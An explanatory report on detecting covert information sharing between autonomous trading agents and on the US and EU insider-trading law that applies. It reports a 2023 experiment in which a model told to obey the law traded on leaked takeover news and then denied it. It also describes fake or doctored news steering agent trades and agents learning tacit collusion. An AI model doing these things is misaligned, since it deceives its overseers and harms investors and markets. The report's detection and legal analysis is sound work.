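# Detecting covert information sharing between autonomous trading agents

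## How autonomous agents trade and who watches them

An autonomous trading agent is software that buys and sells financial assets without a human approving each trade. The person or firm it trades for is its principal. Covert information sharing is the hidden passing of private information, or the hidden coordination of trades, between agents with different principals. Investigators who suspect two people of trading on a leak can read their emails and question them about what they knew, but software leaves different evidence. The main difficulty in detection is telling covert sharing apart from other reasons two programs might trade alike.

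Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell each company's shares. Suppose the highest offer to buy is $40.00 a share and the lowest offer to sell is $40.02. Someone who wants shares immediately pays $40.02. A large buyer soon buys all the shares offered at that price and has to pay $40.03, then $40.05, so buying in quantity raises the buyer's own costs.

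A market maker is a trader, usually a firm, that keeps standing offers to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices, here two cents a share. This works as long as people trade for reasons unrelated to what the company is about to do, but the market maker can lose money when a buyer knows what is coming. If it sells at $40.02 on Monday and a bidder offers $52 a share for the whole company on Thursday, it has lost nearly $12 a share to the buyer. Market makers cannot tell in advance which buyers have such knowledge, so they raise their prices when buying is unusually heavy.

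The buyer in that story is an informed trader, one who trades on knowledge of an asset's value that the price does not yet reflect. This can be lawful, as when an analyst trades on a count of the trucks leaving a factory. It can be unlawful when the knowledge is inside information, which is not public and would matter to an investor. Either way, the informed trader has a reason to buy slowly, because each hurried purchase raises the price of the next.

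### Three kinds of trading software

The oldest kind of trading program follows fixed rules. For example, a programmer might tell it to buy when a share falls 5% below its monthly average and sell when the price recovers. The program does not learn from its trades. It stores its positions and any other data the programmer specified, and it sends only the messages someone wrote into it. If two such programs swap private information, a person built the channel, and an investigator with access to the code has a fair chance of finding it.

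Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that earned more reward become more likely. The developer sets a goal, usually profit, but doesn't specify how to reach it. After many rounds of simulated or real trading, the program has a policy, which maps what it observes (prices, its own holdings, recent orders) to its next action. Most of what it learns is stored in numerical weights that nobody can read as a list of rules. It has no language, and it can't send messages unless someone adds a channel. But other traders' orders move the prices it observes, so it can learn to respond to those orders. That may be enough for two programs to learn to compete less aggressively with each other without exchanging messages, which economists call tacit collusion.

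The newest trading agents run on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, distinguishes AI agents from older automation by their ability to plan and act without predefined rules, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists several types of agent, including "trade execution agents", which analyze markets, devise strategies and carry out transactions under varying degrees of human oversight.

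An autonomous trading agent can read a news story, write down a view of a company and act on that view days later. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes early systems that gave a single model a layered memory, and later ones that split the work as a trading firm would, among an analyst, a researcher, a trader and a risk manager who debate a trade before placing it. It uses a hypothetical case to show how memory can complicate an investigation. On day 1, an agent reads a doctored headline about an upgrade of the chipmaker NVIDIA and stores a note that the company's outlook is good. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. A loss prompts a review on day 9, but the order records don't contain the day 1 note that led to the second purchase.

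Language models differ most from older trading programs in how they communicate. They read text, so a message can reach an agent through anything that supplies it with text, such as a chat with another agent, a shared file or a news feed. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues review, 69% of a set of fake financial news items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. An attacker sent those items, but a friendly sender could use the same route. Messages between agents are also a normal part of dividing work within a firm, as when an analyst agent sends its view to a trader agent, so a log full of such messages doesn't prove covert sharing. Messages are suspicious when they pass between agents of different principals.

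These categories overlap in practice. Developers now use reinforcement learning to tune language models directly on trading rewards, so a single agent may be able both to send messages and to learn restraint from profit alone.

### Where agents trade at the end of 2026

The most visible deployments are at brokers that serve ordinary investors. On May 27, Robinhood (2026), a US broker, announced in *Robinhood is Now Open to Agents* that customers could connect outside AI agents to a dedicated account, at first to trade only shares. The agent can spend only what the customer deposits there. Among Robinhood's competitors, Public launched agents on March 31, Coinbase launched them on June 11 and SoFi launched a product in late June, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026).

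In September Robinhood unveiled agents built into its app, which need no technical skill to set up. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, put the potential audience at roughly 29 million customers. But Robinhood (2026), in *Robinhood Puts the Power of Hedge Funds in Every Trader's Pocket*, reported that only slightly over 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts since May, and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts describes these uses as transactions, which appears to be a misreading. They average about 200 per account per day, which is hard to believe for trades but plausible if most are lookups such as price checks.

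It is also unclear how many of these agents are strictly autonomous. By default, the built-in agents need the customer's approval for every order. Customers can turn approvals off, as PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) reports, but they still bear any losses. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, lists a feature for running a strategy continuously, including overnight, as "coming soon".

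The product's design probably matters more for detection than its size. Customers choose from a few models; the demonstration that Roberts describes offered two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. They can also subscribe their agents to the same data. Robinhood lists 11 outside suppliers, including Nasdaq, which offers a measure of investor sentiment for $10 a month, and a company whose $8 service identifies stocks that are gaining attention on social media. Thousands of agents could soon use the same model and data feed, and they would often make similar trades without any contact between them.

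On June 23, within a month of Robinhood's launch, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other US House Democrats sent 13 questions about trading agents to Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and requested answers by July 31. They asked what liability AI developers bear when their agents trade for retail investors, whether a customer's use of an outside agent relieves the broker of any duties, and whether the SEC had required safeguards such as order-size limits and transaction logs. In the eleventh question, the closest to covert coordination, they asked whether agents trained on similar data or optimized toward similar objectives could contribute to herding or market manipulation. Such herding doesn't require secret communication. None of the 13 questions deals directly with agents that pass each other private information, though Roberts wondered in September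 what would happen if trading agents began to "confer with one another" and moved into or out of an asset together.

The blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by August 13, two weeks after the deadline (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026). Atkins has, however, publicly stated his general position. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*, he rejects the idea that AI demands an entirely new regulatory regime and has said that the SEC will not dictate which models firms use.

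Agents also trade in public contests. Ren and colleagues cite several "live arenas", where agents trade with real money or paper money (a simulated account at real prices). Some of these arenas are also useful as a source of records from outside the agent's control, such as a broker's statement, which are among the things that studies of trading agents collect least often.

Professional traders are warier of language model agents. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. Traders have a stake in that forecast, but FINRA's advice is also cautious for now. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, summarizes the regulator's latest oversight report, in which a quarter of member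 firms reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. Yet the safeguards FINRA suggests for agents include giving them no access to trading systems. This caution does not extend to fixed-rule algorithms, which institutions have used for decades. Some officials are already considering what could happen if agents do trade. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that autonomous trading agents could collude and amplify market swings.

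### Who watches

Four parties watch this trading, and each sees a different part of it. The firm that runs an agent can see the most, including the agent's instructions, inputs, memory and messages, if the firm keeps them. The broker sees its own customers' orders. It must control the risks of the orders it sends to market and report those orders to the consolidated audit trail, a central US database of orders and trades; FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* lists both duties. The exchange sees every order that reaches its own book, whichever broker sent it, but not what the same trader does on other exchanges. The regulator, in the United States the SEC together with FINRA, can use the audit trail to follow orders across brokers and exchanges, and can demand documents from the firms it oversees. The routine search of all these records for signs of abuse is called market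 surveillance. The audit trail may not survive in its present form, since Law360's *SEC's Atkins Floats Takeover Of Key Market Surveillance Tool* reports that the SEC is considering direct oversight of trading instead. As Ren and colleagues observe, the audit trail shows what an agent ordered but no longer shows why, a limit that a change of ownership would not remove.

Retail agents often lack the closest watcher, a compliance department, because they trade for private customers. Robinhood says in its disclosures that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents that customers connect. In the same announcement, it promises that support staff can review a customer's instructions to an agent and the agent's subsequent actions, so at least part of the record exists. Regulators have not excused anyone because of this gap in oversight. FINRA reminds brokers in its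 *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026) that its rules are meant to be technology neutral and still apply when they use AI, and Ren and colleagues note that the European Securities and Markets Authority holds a firm fully responsible for algorithms it gets from third parties.

The company that supplies the model is outside this chain. Robinhood warns that once a customer's data goes to an AI provider, that provider's terms govern it. Foster and Sherman complain that such companies have operated largely outside securities regulation. If both agents in a suspicious pair use the same provider's model, that provider may be the only party with records from both sides.

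### Two agents and a takeover

Suppose two agents, A and B, run by unrelated firms, both buy shares in the same company at about $40. Three days later a bidder announces a takeover at $52 a share, and both firms profit.

The coincidence alone is weak evidence. If 150,000 agents each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of buying that company's shares in those three days, about 150 would buy, and luck alone would produce some 11,000 pairs that look just like A and B. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, but any realistic number yields far more innocent pairs than an investigator could interview. If something about the purchases, such as their size or their timing to the minute, makes luck an unsatisfying explanation, four others remain.

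Both agents may have read the same public data, perhaps a filing that hinted at merger talks. Evidence for this would be an item that both received before they bought. If that item caused the purchases, other agents that received it should also have tended to buy, and A should be less likely to buy in a rerun without it.

Two agents may also buy the same stock without sharing information because both run on the same model, which may favor companies of that type. To check this, an investigator would want to know which model version and settings each firm was using, and would give the same task to a fresh copy with no connection to either firm. The investigator has to measure how often the copy buys over many runs because, as Ren and colleagues point out, these agents do not reliably repeat a decision on identical inputs. They also note that vendors update hosted models, so the version that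 made the trade may no longer be running.

A may have passed information to B, but similar trading alone does not prove it. The investigator also needs to find a channel between the two agents and a message sent through it before B bought, containing something B could not have got from public sources. Where A got the information matters too, because the law treats a leak from the bidder's lawyers differently from something A worked out for itself.

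The last possibility is that each agent has learned to hold back its buying so that both earn more. This would explain how they bought, but not how each came to expect the price to rise. If A and B both buy quickly, they drive the price from $40 towards $52 and leave little profit for either. If both buy a little at a time, the price stays low for longer and each can make more. The agents exchange no messages, so a search of their communications would find nothing. A single takeover would also provide very little evidence, so it has to come from many episodes, or from experiments that replace one agent with a more aggressive rival and record whether the other changes its behavior.

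Agents may lawfully read the same public data or run on the same model. Each is a common source, meaning a lawful shared cause of similar trades, and a test that cannot recognize common sources will flag innocent firms. A message from A to B may amount to insider trading, depending on what it contained and what duties came with the information. Learned restraint is hard to classify under laws written for human agreements. These explanations can also combine. For example, A might post a leaked fact on a public forum that feeds a data service B subscribes to. B's records would then show an ordinary purchase based on data it had paid for, and only A's records would show where the fact came from.

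## Private information: when an agent may not trade on what it holds

Even if an investigator establishes that agent A knew of the $52 bid when it bought shares at $40, the purchase may have been lawful, because the law forbids only some informed trading. The rules differ between the United States and the European Union, so a purchase that is legal in New York can be illegal in Frankfurt.

### What counts as inside information

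No US federal statute explicitly bans insider trading. Courts developed the offense from the general law of fraud, as Axelrod and Engelmyer explain in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*. According to *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a memorandum by Michael, Griswold and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, a person commits the offense by buying or selling securities on the basis of material nonpublic information, in breach of a duty of trust or confidence, and with scienter, the guilty state of mind required for securities fraud.

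Information is material if it is important to the total mix of information investors have, and nonpublic if it has not been widely distributed. When an event is uncertain, US courts consider both its probability and its size. If a $40 stock has a 30% chance of receiving a bid $12 above its price, that chance is worth about $3.60 a share, or 9% of the price, which few investors would ignore.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation, treats information as inside information if it is precise, has not been made public, relates directly or indirectly to a company or its securities, and would be likely to move the price significantly if it became public. A fact is precise if it concerns something that has happened or may reasonably be expected to happen, and is specific enough to support a conclusion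 about the effect on the price. "The board meets on Thursday to approve an offer at $52" is precise enough, but "something is going on at that company" probably isn't. A single step in a long negotiation can qualify before anyone signs a deal. The test for price effect is whether a reasonable investor would be likely to use the information, which is close to the US idea of materiality.

The "made public" condition causes the most trouble for software that reads the web. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) asks whether a fact counts as public when any other diligent investor could have found it, and notes that the Regulation's operative articles don't settle the question. According to the law firm Schjødt, the EU's Court of Justice has since given the term one meaning across the Union. Schjødt criticises the Court for not distinguishing between a company's own news and news from third parties. Its account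 suggests that the Court tied the term to the procedure for official company announcements. If so, an agent that finds a merger document on an unprotected web page holds inside information, even though anyone could have opened the page.

US and EU law also forbid different acts. In the United States, insider dealing requires a purchase or sale, so an owner who learns good news and keeps the shares does not break the law. The European Union also counts cancelling or changing an earlier order. If agent A has a standing order to sell at $41, learns of the bid and withdraws the order, only EU law treats the withdrawal as insider dealing. The difference matters in practice because trading software constantly revises its orders.

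### Whose trust the trader breaks

The US Supreme Court has accepted two theories of the duty. Under the classical theory, insiders such as directors and employees owe a duty to their company's shareholders, and they breach it if they trade with those shareholders while concealing what they know. *Chiarella v. United States* (1980) shows its limits. Chiarella worked for a financial printer, deduced the names of takeover targets from documents sent for printing, and bought the targets' shares. The Court overturned his conviction because he had no relationship with the sellers, and knowing more than they did was not in itself fraud.

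Under the misappropriation theory, traders who owe no duty to a company's shareholders can still be liable if they breach a duty to the source of their information. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), a lawyer bought shares and options in Pillsbury while a client of his firm was planning to bid for it. O'Hagan owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but he did owe one to his firm and its client, and he deceived them by secretly trading on their confidential information. People who receive tips can also be liable if the tipper breached a duty for a personal benefit.

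Under an SEC rule, a person can owe a duty to a source because they agreed to keep a confidence, because the two habitually share confidences, or because they are close family. The law firm O'Melveny notes that courts have not insisted on a formal fiduciary relationship. For trading agents, the duty will usually come from a contract the principal signed, such as a nondisclosure agreement or a data license.

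Unlike US fraud law, EU law can prohibit trading on inside information even when the trader owes nobody a duty. Its prohibition covers directors, shareholders, people who get inside information through their work or criminal activity, and anyone else who knows or ought to know that the information is inside information. If an agent finds a draft takeover announcement on a server a bank left unprotected, the agent's principal may owe nobody a duty under US fraud law, but could not lawfully trade in the EU once aware of what the document was. The difference is smaller for tender offers, which are public offers to buy shares directly from their holders. Once a tender offer is substantially under way, a separate SEC rule bars trading on nonpublic information from the bidder or the target, whether or not the trader owes anyone a duty.

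### Trading "on the basis of" what one knows

US courts disagree about whether a trader must have used inside information or only possessed it. In *United States v. Teicher* (1993), the defendant argued that public information had drawn him to the stocks. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that trading in "knowing possession" of inside information was enough. In *SEC v. Adler* (1998), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida and two neighboring states, required proof of use because a possession test would catch trades that involved no fraud. To keep its test workable, the court allowed a strong inference of use from possession, which the trader could rebut. In *United States v. Smith* (1998), a criminal case, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, adopted the use test but rejected the inference because criminal law doesn't permit presumptions of fact.

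The SEC tried to settle the matter in 2000 with Rule 10b5-1, under which a trade is "on the basis of" inside information if the trader was aware of the information at the time. Some courts have kept applying their earlier tests, and in 2016 the Eleventh Circuit again required that the trader actually use the information. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question. Axelrod and Engelmyer think courts may now feel freer to reject the SEC's definition, because the Supreme Court has stopped deferring to agencies' readings of statutes.

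The disagreement matters more now that AI can produce a respectable reason for almost any trade. Axelrod and Engelmyer describe someone who learns a company's secret, asks an AI system about the stock, gets a detailed case for buying it and later presents that analysis as the reason for the trade. The analysis might create reasonable doubt under the use test, but a court that applies the possession test would give it little weight. Axelrod and Engelmyer concede that a few web searches could have served the same purpose ten years ago, though less persuasively. The defense can also backfire because the query is timestamped. If an investor who had never asked about drug companies asks about a single one an hour after a call from that company's lawyer, prosecutors can use the query as evidence.

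When an agent makes the trading decision itself, an investigator can rerun it with and without the leaked document, just as with a suspected common source. If the agent buys in, say, 90 of 100 runs with the document and 88 of 100 without, the leak made little difference. This test is impossible with a human trader, who can't forget one fact and decide again. However, in a court that applies the possession test, even identical results with and without the document would not help the defense much.

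Rule 10b5-1 also protects trades that a person planned before learning any private information, and the plan may be a written formula, an algorithm or a computer program. A language model agent fits this protection badly because, unlike a fixed-rule program that its owner leaves alone, it can read something new after it starts and trade differently. The SEC accused former executive Terren Peizer of starting to trade too soon after adopting a 10b5-1 plan. *Rule 10b5-1 Plans* (2026) reports that the agency agreed in August 2026 to drop the civil case following a presidential pardon. The rule now imposes a 90-day wait before trading, which makes a repeat unlikely.

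EU law is closest to *Adler*. In *Spector Photo Group* (2009), the Court of Justice presumed that someone who trades while holding inside information has used it, but allowed that person to prove otherwise.

### What it means for an agent to hold information

These rules depend on a court being able to work out what the trader knew. When the trader is a software agent, a fact may be stored in the model's weights from its training data, held in a database that the agent can search, or included in the text that the agent processes just before it trades. An agent that can search a database has not necessarily read every file in it.

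Poelzig and Dittrich (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation*, argue that information counts once the agent has processed it as input. They reason that software is neither a natural nor a legal person, so it can't commit the offense itself and someone else has to answer for its trades. To determine who, they turn to Article 9(1) of the Regulation, which gives a firm a defense when an employee trades on its behalf. The defense would be pointless unless such trades counted as the firm's own. They conclude that an agent's trades belong to its user in the same way.

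They argue that a user can possess inside information that no human has seen, because Article 8(1) refers to a person who "possesses" the information and doesn't mention knowing it. But access alone isn't enough. In *Spector*, the Court presumed that a trader who held inside information had used it, because such information is normally part of the decision to trade, and for an agent this can be true only of information that it took in.

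This reading makes it hard for users to defend themselves, because the law presumes that a trader who holds inside information used it, and the owner of a neural network can rarely show why it made a particular trade. Poelzig and Dittrich propose a "compliance by design" defense. Article 9(1) protects a firm whose internal arrangements effectively keep inside information away from the employee who decides on the trade. The proposal would extend this protection to firms that use agents and, by analogy, to private individuals. Users would not be liable for an agent's trading on inside information if they had taken technical precautions that were reasonable given the state of the art, the risk and the cost, such as cutting off the agent's access to sensitive files. Telling the agent to obey the law would hardly be enough. In a 2023 experiment that Poelzig and Dittrich describe, a model given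 such an instruction still bought shares on leaked news of a takeover, then denied it.

The proposal seems sensible, but a court would have to stretch the text to adopt it. Article 9(1) describes arrangements that keep information from a "natural person", which an agent is not. Ordinary investors present a bigger problem, because Article 8(4) covers outsiders only if they know or ought to know that they hold inside information, and a retail customer whose agent picks up a leaked memo overnight may have no idea. Attributing possession to the customer doesn't make the customer aware of it. Poelzig and Dittrich accept that the intent or negligence required for penalties may be impossible to prove when nobody could have predicted the agent's decision. Their theory works best for professional firms, whose staff choose what the agent can read.

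When an AI agent trades on inside information, American lawyers look for a human state of mind. Michael and colleagues knew of no reported case of insider trading by or through an AI model as of July 2026, but they expect the SEC to concentrate on the people around the model. A firm is at risk if employees designed, deployed or supervised an agent, or set its permissions, while they knew, or consciously avoided knowing, that it could use inside information in breach of a duty. The SEC might ask who approved each data source, whether anyone knew what it contained, and whether a person reviewed the agent's output. The firm may be treated as knowing what those employees knew, but it isn't automatically treated as knowing everything its staff know.

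The two approaches lead to different results when nobody noticed that the agent had private information. Suppose a configuration error exposes a confidential file, and an agent reads it and buys. Under Poelzig and Dittrich's theory, the user possessed the information and has to show adequate precautions. In the United States, a charge of insider trading looks weak unless someone saw the error and chose not to correct it, though the firm may have failed in its separate duty to prevent misuse. The agent's input records could be enough to open a case in Europe, while a US investigator would also need emails and approval forms that show what people knew.

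Neither approach handles information in a model's weights well. Gesmer Updegrove's *AI, MNPI, and the SEC* points out that a model can retain patterns from confidential training data for months, with no record of which data influenced which output. The SEC has not brought a case on this theory. It would also be hard to tell when such information was too old to matter.

### A conclusion drawn from public data

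Suppose agent A had never seen a leak, but had concluded that a bid was coming by combining satellite images of the target's parking lots, job advertisements and the movements of corporate jets. This conclusion is nonpublic and possibly precise, and it would move the price, so on a literal reading of the EU definition, A has created its own inside information.

Recital 28, in the Regulation's preamble, avoids this result by stating that research and estimates based on publicly available data "should not per se be regarded as inside information". Poelzig and Dittrich count data as publicly available if members of the public could lawfully obtain it, however much it costs to collect. They cite the UK regulator's example of a train passenger who sees a factory on fire and calls a broker to sell shares in the company that owns it. Hacked data would not qualify. The protection is somewhat weak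 because a preamble only guides interpretation, and the recital makes an exception for some research whose publication the market routinely expects. In a shorter article, Poelzig and Dittrich recommend moving the protection into the Regulation's operative text.

The US counterpart, the mosaic theory, is more permissive in one respect. An analyst may combine public and nonpublic information, provided that no single piece is both nonpublic and material and that no duty or contract forbids its use. An analyst could use a supplier's remark about a slow week, but not a leaked deal memo, however much public research accompanied it. Axelrod and Engelmyer note that the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam tried a mosaic defense and failed. An agent's fluent analysis of 40 public sources therefore proves little until an investigator has checked that the agent used no other sources.

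### A deal document in a shared knowledge base

Suppose a bank's merger advisers and its fund managers use agents that search the same document store. An adviser saves a draft merger agreement there. While researching one of the merging companies, a fund manager's agent searches the store, retrieves one paragraph of the draft, and then buys the company's shares. Michael and colleagues call this danger cross-deal contamination.

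The paragraph is inside information, and the bank owes its client confidentiality. Under Poelzig and Dittrich's test, the bank's trading side did not possess the draft while it was only in the store, but did once the search returned the paragraph. The search log is therefore the best evidence of possession, provided it records the results as well as the agent's queries. A US investigator would also want to know who connected the trading agent to the store and what they thought the store contained.

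The case is harder when the trading agent never sees the draft itself. The advisers' agent reads the draft and saves a note, "strong buy, high confidence", and the trading agent finds only that note. The European Union treats acting on a recommendation as insider dealing if the person who acts knows or ought to know that it is based on inside information. The note doesn't show this, so the investigator has to find out what the agent that wrote it had read. Both agents here work for one bank, but if the store belonged to a vendor that served several firms, the same note could reveal one principal's secret to another.

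### News of one company, trades in another

Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the biopharmaceutical company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to acquire it. Panuwat then bought options in Incyte, another drug developer, and profited when Incyte's shares rose. The SEC sued on a theory called shadow trading, which means using one company's secrets to trade another's securities. A jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024. The district court reasoned that news about Medivation was material to Incyte because the two companies belonged to a niche part of the market, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider "Shadow" Theory of Insider Trading*. In September 2024 the judge refused a new trial and ordered Panuwat to pay $321,000, according to Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*.

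The appeal is largely about whether Panuwat's duty to Medivation covered his trade in Incyte. Medivation's policy barred employees from using its secrets to trade in "another publicly traded company", followed by a list that included customers, partners and competitors. Panuwat argues that the list was complete and didn't cover Incyte, but the district court read it as a set of examples. Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that at the June 11 hearing one judge called the SEC's reading a "stretch" and another pressed the defense. Akin expects Panuwat to win a new trial at most. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. If it upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the shadow trading theory.

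The EU definition of inside information covers information that relates "directly or indirectly" to a company, however a company's policy is worded. The argument would therefore be about whether news of Medivation was precise enough to indicate an effect on Incyte's price.

An agent could make Panuwat's trade without anyone suggesting it. Many firms keep a restricted list of companies whose secrets they hold and block trades in those companies. If an agent that optimizes for profit has read about a merger and can't buy the target, it may buy the target's closest rival simply because the two share prices tend to move together. Michael and colleagues warn that blocking trades in one company may not be enough, because a nondisclosure agreement can forbid any financial gain from the deal information.

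### Another agent's coming orders

If agent B knows that agent A will buy 500,000 shares tomorrow, B can profit by front-running the order, even if it knows nothing about the company. B buys at $40.02, A's purchases push the price up, and B sells to A at $40.30, gaining 28 cents a share.

The EU widened its definition of inside information in 2024 to cover more of these cases. The part about pending orders had applied to people who execute orders for clients, but the law firm Arthur Cox explains that, in practice, a broader range of people can learn of a coming order. That part now also covers what someone knows from managing a fund or a firm's own account. Article 9(5) expressly allows A to act on its own plans. If A sends those plans to B and the order is large enough to move the price, B probably holds inside information. This is less certain if A has not yet turned the plan into an order,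 though the general definition might cover it.

B could also work out A's plans by watching the market. If A buys 1,000 shares every two minutes, B may infer that more orders are coming. Poelzig and Dittrich consider this lawful because it is research on public data, although they think it harms markets by making informed trading more expensive. B's orders could be identical whether it inferred the plan or learned it from private information, so an investigator would need evidence of how B learned of it.

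In the United States the answer again depends on duty. Brokers must protect their customers' orders. In December 2025 the trading firm Virtu agreed to a $2.5 million penalty, according to Gesmer Updegrove, to settle SEC allegations that it had failed to keep its own traders away from customers' order data, which staff could reach through a shared login. But a fund can generally tell another fund what it intends to buy, because misappropriation involves deceiving the source of the information, and here the source has agreed to share it. If two principals let their agents exchange plans, insider trading law would probably not apply to them, though the rules against manipulation and collusion might. If agent A disclosed its principal's plans to agent B without permission, A's principal would be the victim, but there might be nobody to charge, because A is software and B's principal never promised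 A's principal anything.

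## A tip: what the law asks of the giver and the receiver

Suppose A's message to B is about the takeover itself. A acts for an investment firm that is helping to finance the bid and has signed a nondisclosure agreement with the bidder. A finds the $52 offer in the firm's files and tells B, which trades for an unrelated fund and buys shares at $40. Lawyers call whoever discloses inside information the tipper and whoever receives it the tippee. In the European Union, the disclosure can be an offense even if nobody trades. US law usually requires proof that the tipper gained something from the disclosure, a condition that comes from a 1983 case about a man who had exposed a fraud.

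### The analyst and the insurance fraud

Raymond Dirks analyzed insurance companies for a New York broker. In March 1973 Ronald Secrist, a former officer of Equity Funding of America, told Dirks that the company had vastly overstated its assets, and urged him to verify the fraud and expose it. Dirks went to Los Angeles, where senior managers denied the fraud but some employees confirmed it. A *Wall Street Journal* bureau chief declined to write the story for fear of libel. Dirks discussed the allegations openly with clients and investors, and five investment advisers sold more than $16 million of Equity Funding stock. Within two weeks the price fell from $26 to less than $15, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading, and California's insurance authorities uncovered the fraud.

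The SEC censured Dirks for passing the allegations to people who then sold. In its view, anyone who knowingly received confidential information from a company insider had to publish it or refrain from trading. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that view by six votes to three in *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983). Justice Lewis Powell's majority opinion applied the rule from *Chiarella* that knowing more than the other side of a trade is not in itself fraud. Dirks had no duty of his own to Equity Funding's shareholders, so any duty had to derive from Secrist's. A tippee takes on the insider's duty only if the insider breached it by disclosing the information and the tippee knows, or should know, of the breach.

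An insider can disclose confidential information without breaching a duty, for example by answering an analyst's question in the honest belief that the answer is already public. The majority therefore made the breach depend on the purpose of the disclosure, and judged the purpose by "whether the insider personally will benefit, directly or indirectly, from his disclosure". The SEC objected that people could nearly always invent a business reason for a leak. Powell replied that courts could look for objective facts, such as a payment or a gain in reputation that would bring future earnings. They could also infer a benefit from a relationship that suggested an exchange of favors or an intention to benefit the recipient. A gift of information to "a trading relative or friend" would count too, since it resembles trading for oneself and giving away the profits.

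Powell wanted a clear test largely to protect analysts, who work by questioning company officers and cannot share every answer with the whole market at once. Under the SEC's rule, analysts would have had to rely on the agency to show restraint in choosing whom to sue. Secrist and the employees had received nothing and wanted only to expose the fraud. They had broken no duty, so Dirks did not inherit one from them.

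### How small a benefit can be

Lower courts later accepted very modest benefits. Examples in Vollmer's *Explaining Dirks* (2021) include a useful networking contact in one case and an iPhone, live lobsters, a gift card and a jar of honey in another.

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Newman* (2014) briefly made it harder to prove that a tipper had benefited from a tip. Hedge fund portfolio managers Todd Newman and Anthony Chiasson made about $4 million and $68 million for their funds, respectively, by trading on early earnings figures from Dell and NVIDIA. The Dell figures came from Rob Ray, in Dell's investor relations department, and passed through two analysts to reach Newman and three to reach Chiasson. Prosecutors argued that Ray had benefited from career advice from Sandy Goyal, the first analyst in the chain. But Goyal had begun giving the advice more than a year before the tips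 started and routinely did the same for other colleagues. If that was a benefit, the court wrote, "practically anything would qualify". It threw out both convictions and held that a friendship could support an inference of benefit only if it was "meaningfully close" and produced an exchange of at least potential financial or similar value.

The Supreme Court removed part of that requirement two years later, in *Salman v. United States*. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* sets out the facts. Maher Kara, an investment banker at Citigroup, gave merger news to his older brother, Michael, who passed it to Bassam Salman, the brother of Maher's fiancée. Michael once called Maher to ask for a favor, turned down an offer of money and asked for information instead. Maher then told him that a Citigroup client was about to buy Biosite. Salman and a relative made more than $1.5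 million from the tips, nearly $1 million of it on Biosite.

The Court upheld Salman's conviction 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Salman v. United States*. A tip to a brother was a gift to a trading relative, and that was enough even if Maher got nothing of financial value. The Department of Justice had also argued for a broader rule, under which any disclosure without a corporate purpose would meet the test. That rule would have made the benefit easy to prove against agents, since A's message to a competitor's software serves no purpose of the company. But the Court decided the case on the gift alone and, as the law firm Winston & Strawn points out, left open how close the relationship must be.

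The Second Circuit faced that gap in the case of Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at S.A.C. Capital. Martoma paid for consultations with a doctor who was working on the trial of an Alzheimer's drug, learned early that the drug had performed poorly, and made trades that earned $275 million. *Insider Trading and the Primacy of the Legislature* (Pino, 2020) compares the two opinions in which the court upheld his conviction. In 2017 the majority reasoned that a gift of information to anyone was enough if the tipper expected the recipient to trade. In 2018 it replaced that opinion with one that kept *Newman*'s requirement of a close relationship for gifts, but held that an intention to benefit the recipient could satisfy the benefit requirement on its own. Judge Rosemary Pooler dissented both times, objecting that prosecutors could now prove a "benefit" without showing that the tipper had gained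 anything. Pino concludes that the benefit requirement is functionally obsolete in the Second Circuit.

### Arguments for narrowing the test or dropping it

Vollmer, a former deputy general counsel of the SEC, thinks courts have misread *Dirks*, based on Powell's drafts of the opinion. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's comments made personal gain central to the opinion late in the drafting. The passage about gifts and friendships came from an article a practicing lawyer published in a legal newspaper a week before the oral argument. Every draft described those relationships as grounds for an inference. In Powell's other opinions, an inference was something a jury may draw or refuse to draw, unlike a presumption, which shifts the burden of producing evidence. On Vollmer's reading, the tipper must receive cash or something else of value within a short time, and a gift to a brother is only evidence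 that this happened. *Salman* might then have been decided differently.

The history is persuasive evidence of what Powell intended, though Vollmer acknowledges that using a court's internal papers is controversial. Judges are bound by the published opinion and by *Salman*, so the strict reading is an argument to make to a future Supreme Court, and a prosecutor today can rely on a gift.

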